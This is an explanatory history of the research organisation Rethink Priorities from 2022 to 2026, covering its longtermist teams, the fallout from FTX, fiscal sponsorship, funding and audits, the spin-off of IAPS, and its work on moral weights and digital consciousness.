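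Little of this work could be published. The department's main public report of 2022 estimated how many Americans had heard of effective altruism and what they thought of it. Commissions were a difficult way to fund growth because clients usually needed answers too quickly for Moss to hire someone after a request arrived. The team therefore turned down some large jobs even when the client offered enough money. To accept them, it needed donations to pay for staff in advance.

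### Two longtermist teams and the fall of FTX

The longtermism department grew from three people at the start of 2022 to 19 by November, including temporary fellows and contractors. Twelve worked on AI governance and seven on a team called General Longtermism.

The AI governance team took its priorities from Open Philanthropy, other interested organisations and its own judgement. Its members collected policy proposals that the US government might adopt, studied how to monitor the chips used to train AI, and looked at whether the United States and China could agree on safety measures. With Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, they designed a survey asking experts which intermediate goals the field should pursue. In September they held a retreat for AI strategy researchers. They kept some work private, either because it might help someone do harm or because it answered a narrow question for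 one reader.

Linch Zhang led General Longtermism, which aimed its work at a different customer, the Future Fund. The fund used money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make grants for improving humanity's long-term prospects. It had so much to give that it needed projects large enough to use the money. Zhang's team looked for "megaprojects" that might reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

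The team gathered a few hundred ideas and cut them to just over 100. They scored each on its impact at full scale, its cost, its risks, how feasible it was, and whether the team was well placed to help. Promising or disputed ideas went on to a "speedrun", about ten hours of research by one person. Zhang had planned 20 speedruns, and the team had finished 13 when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned, as Beckstead and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*.

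By then the team had spent about $721,000 that year and had an average of five full-time equivalents. Zhang guessed that the money available to effective altruism had fallen to roughly a quarter of its January level, partly because technology shares had also dropped. Few donors could now afford a megaproject. The collapse removed the team's main reason for existing, but some of its work was still useful. Zhang explained that the team had already been moving towards smaller projects, because good ones were much easier to find. One fellow had studied using ultraviolet light to kill airborne germs, and another researcher had started Condor Camp, which introduced talented Brazilian students to longtermism. The team had enough money from other sources to last until the end of 2023 and was considering whether to keep looking for new projects or join the AI governance team.

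### Special Projects

Zhang had also encouraged Rethink Priorities to start Special Projects, which opened in July 2022. Many promising projects had founders and ideas but nobody to run payroll or handle legal duties. Rethink Charity had been Rethink Priorities' fiscal sponsor until 2020, and Rethink Priorities now offered the same service to others.

The programme supported projects that the organisation's staff had started, such as Condor Camp, and outside projects such as Epoch, a research group that forecasts the development of AI. Rethink Priorities became Epoch's fiscal sponsor and helped with its first hiring round. Under this arrangement, the founders decide what to research and whom to hire, while the sponsor makes sure the project spends its grants properly.

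Each project raises its own money and includes the cost of the Special Projects team in its budget. Epoch's donors therefore paid for Epoch's administration, and Rethink Priorities did not have to use donations meant for its own research. The programme makes Rethink Priorities' accounts harder to read, because their totals include money passed through to other groups. The direct costs of the supported projects were $5.1 million in 2023, according to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*.

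### Who paid in 2022

Wildeford gave a breakdown of the year's income when a reader asked in 2023 where the money came from. He counted about $10.7 million:

| Source | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 40% | $4.3 million |
| Other foundations and institutions | 29% | $3.1 million |
| Individuals giving over $100,000 | 18% | $1.9 million |
| Services to clients other than Open Philanthropy | 6% | $0.6 million |
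| EA Funds | 4% | $0.4 million |
| Individuals giving under $100,000 | 3% | $0.3 million |

Wildeford took these numbers from a database himself and warned that he might have made a mistake. The audited accounts show revenue of $12.8 million. Part of the gap may come from accounting rules, which count a grant when the donor awards it and a fee when the researchers deliver the work. The same rules make fees appear to have risen from $82,000 in 2021 to $1.24 million in 2022, but the cash that clients paid fell from $1.1 million to $0.6 million, because many had paid in advance.

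Open Philanthropy's 40 per cent share of funding understates how much Rethink Priorities depended on it, because it was also the main client and the reader whom the researchers most often hoped to influence. If Open Philanthropy lost interest, Rethink Priorities would lose both income and much of its effect on the world. The global health department was especially exposed, since one funder had covered its entire cost. In November 2022 the department was waiting to hear whether that grant would continue. Open Philanthropy gave support in December, and in November 2023 it recommended two more grants totalling $670,000, partly for global health research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities*.

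Large funders also disliked covering the full cost of projects. In several cases a major grantmaker had given only 25% or 50% of what Rethink Priorities requested, expecting it to find the rest elsewhere. At the end of 2022, donors had restricted $7.6 million of the organisation's $10.4 million in net assets to particular purposes, including $2.7 million for AI, $2.0 million for other longtermist work and about $250,000 for surveys. In 2021 a staff member had told Rethink Priorities' readers that an unrestricted dollar was worth perhaps one and a half to two times as much as a restricted one, because it could pay for work on new subjects before there were results to show a large funder.

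Some of the income had come, directly or indirectly, from a bankrupt donor that the auditors did not name, presumably part of the FTX group. A bankruptcy court can sometimes make a charity return such gifts. The board took legal advice and judged the risk small, and by July 2023 nobody had asked for the money back. Greig wrote that the organisation's reserves kept it from feeling "existentially threatened", but that it would have to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found other funders. It needed another $5.3 million by the end of 2022 just to stay the same size and hold 18 months of reserves.

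## 2023–2026: funding limits and the separation of the AI policy work

By mid-2023 Rethink Priorities had 70 staff of its own and, to the founders' surprise, more people who wanted to manage than people to manage. The founders thought they could easily absorb another dozen hires, but they called a lack of money their biggest bottleneck. Wildeford guessed that they would raise less that year than in 2022.

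Rethink Priorities had 70 employees in July 2023, which is a better measure of its size than the often-quoted figure of about 130 staff. The larger figure comes from its review that month, which also counted five employees who had not started yet, 30 contractors who worked varying amounts, and 25 people at outside projects the organisation sponsored, who took direction from their own projects' leaders.

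### The founders' review of their first five years

That year Wildeford and Davis revisited the principles they had announced in 2018. They had followed their rule about quick publication for two years, then moved away from it because a mistake does more harm when a funder is about to spend millions based on the answer. Rethink Priorities' global health reports now stated how confident the researchers were and how long they had spent. But in the July review, the organization admitted that its staff had worked too long on several pieces and would have achieved more by releasing them earlier.

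The founders thought their biggest early mistake was starting projects without a credible plan for who would use the results and how to reach them. They had relied too much on the hope that research would have an effect on its own.

The founders also regretted how little they had done to measure their influence. A research organisation is often two or three steps away from any change in the world, so tracing its effects takes a lot of work. Public impact reports needed the founders' own time, and donors were usually less willing to fund them than to fund more research. This was a serious gap, because the founders had promised to close the organisation if they saw no impact, and they could hardly judge that without good measurements. By 2023 they thought a complete shutdown very unlikely, but they accepted that some departments might be achieving little and said they would move resources elsewhere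 if so.

Rapid growth had also affected the staff. The organisation's twice-yearly anonymous surveys suggested that they were still happy, but somewhat less so than before.

### Staff and spending after 2023

Rethink Priorities expected to end 2023 with 72 permanent staff and core spending of about $11.4 million, according to Kieran Greig's *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (2023). The staff had worked on about 160 pieces of research, and a little over half of it was not public.

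Greig also wrote that this research had directly informed more than $10 million of other organisations' grants. The summary does not list the grants or explain how the total was calculated, so readers cannot check it. It is also unclear how much of the money would have gone to the same places without the research. If the research redirected only a tenth of it, that would be about $1 million, in a year when Rethink Priorities spent $11.4 million. The organisation also hoped to influence things other than grants, but those are harder to count.

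The next year the organisation shrank, as Rethink Priorities reported in its appeal to donors at the end of 2024:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff at year's end | 72 | 61 |
| Full-time equivalents | about 70 | 57 |
| Core spending, as forecast late in the year | $11.4 million | $10.3 million |
| Share spent on AI and existential security | 33% | 38% |
| Approximate amount spent on everything else | $7.6 million | $6.4 million |

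Rethink Priorities hired eight people in 2024, so about 19 must have left if it counted staff the same way in both years. Spending on AI held steady at just under $4 million, so the whole cut came from other departments. Some of the apparent cut to those departments may come from relabelling, since other teams also worked on AI and the 2024 category was broad.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, areas that Rethink Priorities had helped to establish. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of Rethink Priorities' work on these animals over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but no funder had made the same commitment for shrimp or wild animals. Open Philanthropy continued to fund the core work on other farmed animals. The founders had warned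 in 2023 that one donor's change of mind could do this kind of damage.

By mid-2023 the global health department had completed 23 commissioned reports, 78% of them for Open Philanthropy, according to Rethink Priorities. The department later found other large clients, and the 12 commissioned projects it completed in 2025 included two for the Gates Foundation and one for the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. After the United States paused foreign aid that January, the team also raised money for a guide to help donors respond to the cuts. Paid work left researchers only 5–10% of their time for questions they chose themselves. Open Philanthropy offered to match up to $400,000 in unrestricted gifts to the department through 2027, and by late 2025 the department had raised about $100,000 towards the match.

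### What became of the Existential Security Team

In spring 2023, the General Longtermism team, which had lost its main intended funder when FTX collapsed, renamed itself the Existential Security Team. It planned to help people start projects that would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Ben Snodin, main author of the published strategy (Rethink Priorities, 2023), wrote that most of the best "megaproject" ideas had not really needed to be huge, and that many looked valuable even at a small scale.

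Snodin and three colleagues would research project ideas, look for founders, and support them. They planned to write five detailed proposals by the end of June and present them to a group of entrepreneurs that summer. They would also find unusually able people first and then match them with a project, and they hoped to employ one or two would-be founders for three to twelve months. The team aimed to launch one promising project by the end of October.

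This plan changed within a month of publication. After a retreat in June, the four dropped their other research to concentrate on launching projects and limited themselves to AI for the rest of 2023. Most of their best ideas already concerned AI, and a small team could build better contacts in one field. Zhang continued separate research on longtermist strategy.

In March 2024 a reader noticed that Rethink Priorities' website no longer listed anyone under existential security or AI governance. Wildeford replied in May that the members of both teams were now working under "a new banner", which he did not name. At least some of the work seems to have moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that grew out of the AI governance team. Renan Araujo, who appears to be the "Renan" among Snodin's three colleagues, later became IAPS's director of programmes.

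### IAPS and its slow separation

By mid-2023 the AI governance team had narrowed its work to China, US regulation, the conduct of AI companies, and the chips used to train AI. It now favoured quick answers for governments and companies that were about to make decisions. One of its questions was how the United States should change the semiconductor export limits it had introduced in 2022.

The team became IAPS later that year. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, Rethink Priorities described its mission as reducing the risks from the most advanced AI systems through long research projects and rapid briefings. Open Philanthropy recommended a $2.9 million grant for its salaries and other running costs, and added about $828,000 in April 2024. Rethink Priorities remained legally responsible for the institute and still counted its costs as core spending in 2024.

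While this team worked on regulation, the survey department asked Americans about it. The department designed its nationally representative 2023 survey to repeat and extend other recent polls, which helps show whether an earlier result depended on one pollster's wording. Respondents were cautious about AI and favoured federal regulation, but they thought other dangers, such as nuclear war, were more likely to cause human extinction. Advocates of regulation might therefore win more support by talking about harms from AI other than extinction, though an opinion poll cannot establish which argument would persuade people.

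Rethink Priorities announced in November 2025 that IAPS would become a fully separate organisation in 2026. When a reader asked why, Rethink Priorities replied that both groups expected to have more impact apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. This is a weak explanation for giving up its largest area of work, but it fits how IAPS had developed, with a focus on Washington that the other departments did not share. Preparing for the split gave Rethink Priorities' operations staff extra work in 2025.

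There is no public sign that the separation is complete. An undated IAPS governance page still describes Rethink Priorities as the institute's fiscal sponsor, whose staff meet its operational needs and whose board oversees it. The page may be out of date.

### Davis becomes sole chief executive

In July 2024 Davis became the only chief executive. Wildeford stayed at Rethink Priorities to work on AI projects and continued to advise IAPS. Rethink Priorities attributed the change to its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. The founders had already divided the work in practice. Wildeford had written in May that he spent almost all his time on AI.

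The chief operating officer also left in 2024 and set up a consulting business. Rethink Priorities paid the business about $74,000 that year, partly to help a successor settle in. Carolyn Footitt took the post permanently in 2025.

Wildeford has since moved further from Rethink Priorities. In 2025 he became chief strategy officer of IAPS when Jenny Marron, formerly of the White House National Security Council, became its executive director. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* describes him as a co-founder of the institute. He is now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which seeks support from both US parties for policies on superintelligent AI, according to the profile *Peter Wildeford* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The *Future of Life Institute Podcast* gives him the same title. IAPS's *Peter Wildeford* page still lists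 him as chief strategy officer, so he may hold both posts, but the MATS profile mentions IAPS only as past work.

### Worldview Investigations

The Worldview Investigations team, a group of philosophers and quantitative researchers launched in 2023, returned to the founders' original problem of comparing hits-based giving with safer health programmes. It finished the first stage of the Moral Weight Project and built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

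To make such a comparison, a donor has to convert very different results into one unit and decide how to treat small chances of enormous benefits. The second decision can change which option the donor chooses. Suppose $1 million spent on a health programme reliably saves 200 lives, while the same sum spent on preventing a catastrophe has a one in 10 million chance of saving 8 billion people. Multiplying that chance by the number of people gives an expected 800 lives saved, four times as many. But if the true chance is one in 100 million, the expected number falls to 80, and the health programme saves more. A donor who ignores all chances below one in a million would choose the health programme in either case.

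Nobody can measure a chance that small, and reasonable people disagree about how much risk a donor should accept. The team therefore studied risk aversion alongside the model in a series of articles called *Causes and Uncertainty*. Donors can use the model to see which assumptions affect the choice of the best cause, but it cannot settle which cause is best. In 2024, Rethink Priorities released two more tools for donors who are unsure which moral view is right.

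The team's other large subject is whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2025 it developed the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether an AI system might matter morally. As in the invertebrate review, the main difficulty is the lack of an accepted theory.

The simplest way to combine theories is a weighted average. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a system has a 2% chance of being conscious if one theory is true and a 50% chance if a rival theory is true. Weighting the first theory at 75% and the rival at 25% gives an overall chance of 14%. Reversing the weights gives 38%. Studying the system more closely may improve the 2% and 50% estimates, but it does much less to settle how far to trust each theory, so the range that different weights produce is more useful than any single number.

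The team also made what Rethink Priorities calls the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. Individual donors were important to this research. One paid for a model of the probability of digital consciousness, and another gave unrestricted money that let the team choose its own questions. Large foundations had shown less interest. The team expected to spend about $825,000 in 2025, down from roughly $1.25 million in 2023, a figure estimated from its 11% share of spending that year. In *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025), Rethink Priorities told donors that the team could use another $2 million.

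### Core spending and the audited total

Rethink Priorities planned a no-growth core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and thought it could make good use of at least $9.3 million (Davis, Greig and colleagues, *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, 2025). The $7.5 million is about a third below core spending in 2023, but it excludes IAPS.

In 2023, AI took 23% of core spending and existential security took 10%, together about $3.8 million. The organisation spent about $7.6 million on everything else, almost the same as its 2026 budget. By this rough calculation, the departure of the AI policy work can account for nearly all of the fall in spending.

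The match is less exact than it looks. If prices rise by 3% a year, Rethink Priorities would need about $8.3 million in 2026 to buy what $7.6 million bought in 2023, so the remaining departments would be somewhat smaller in real terms. The 2023 shares also include part of the cost of the operations team, and Rethink Priorities keeps paying some of that cost after a department leaves. The 2026 budget also includes new work on AI. Spending by the other departments varied between those years, since the same subtraction for 2024 leaves only $6.4 million.

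Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* puts total expenses at $14.3 million in 2023 and $20.4 million in 2024, even though core spending fell that year. The difference between total and core spending comes mostly from Special Projects. Rethink Priorities includes a sponsored project in its accounts if it legally owns the project's money and has final authority over how to use it. The project's salaries and grants then appear as Rethink Priorities' own.

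In May 2024, Wildeford wrote that these projects had more than 50 people working on AI. At the end of the year, sponsored projects held $6.6 million of the $10.4 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had $1.9 million of this, and Epoch had $1.4 million. Grants to other nonprofits added another $3.5 million to expenses in 2024, up from nothing in 2023. The $20.4 million is therefore nearly double the true size of Rethink Priorities' research.

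For 2023, core spending ($11.4 million) plus the cost of sponsored projects ($5.1 million) does not match the audited total either. The sum is $16.5 million, about $2 million more than the auditors found. The core figure was a forecast, and the audited accounts leave out any project whose money Rethink Priorities did not legally control.

According to its accounts, Rethink Priorities also returned $1.7 million to unnamed donors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024. The total matches a cut of about $2.1 million to its stated net assets for the end of 2022, so the gifts probably date from that year or earlier. The FTX bankruptcy is a likely explanation for the returns.

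Fee income, mostly for research, rose from $1.7 million to $1.9 million in 2024, and net assets free of donor restrictions grew from about $1 million to $4.7 million. Even so, in late 2025 the staff described their unrestricted money as very limited. They planned to spend about $915,000 on work on invertebrates through the end of 2026, all of it from donors who had chosen that cause.

### New AI work and the position in late 2026

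As IAPS prepared to leave, Rethink Priorities began building another AI team. Its staff said there was plenty to do outside Washington policy, and that they might be especially good at helping new groups start and exploring new research questions. The AI Strategy team would look for gaps in AI safety work, advise funders and others on them, and help launch projects to fill them. The Existential Security Team had set out to do similar work in 2023. The new team's estimated spending was $25,000 in 2025, and it needed $270,000 for its basic work in 2026 or $525,000 for the full plan. A separate AI Cognition Initiative would continue the Worldview Investigations team's research on digital minds.

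Davis also expected many wealthy new donors to look for effective ways to give in 2026, and wanted comparisons between causes ready for them. Some existing donors also became more generous. In August, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) announced in Dane Valerie's *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) that it had raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. None of that increase was for Rethink Priorities, but research that improves even a small part of such a budget could be worth far more than it costs.

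In the same thread, Rethink Priorities advertised for a new director of global health to set the department's strategy and lead its fundraising. It was also looking for someone to test where AI could reliably help with its research and operations. The update gave no staff total, so the latest firm count is 61 people, from late 2024.
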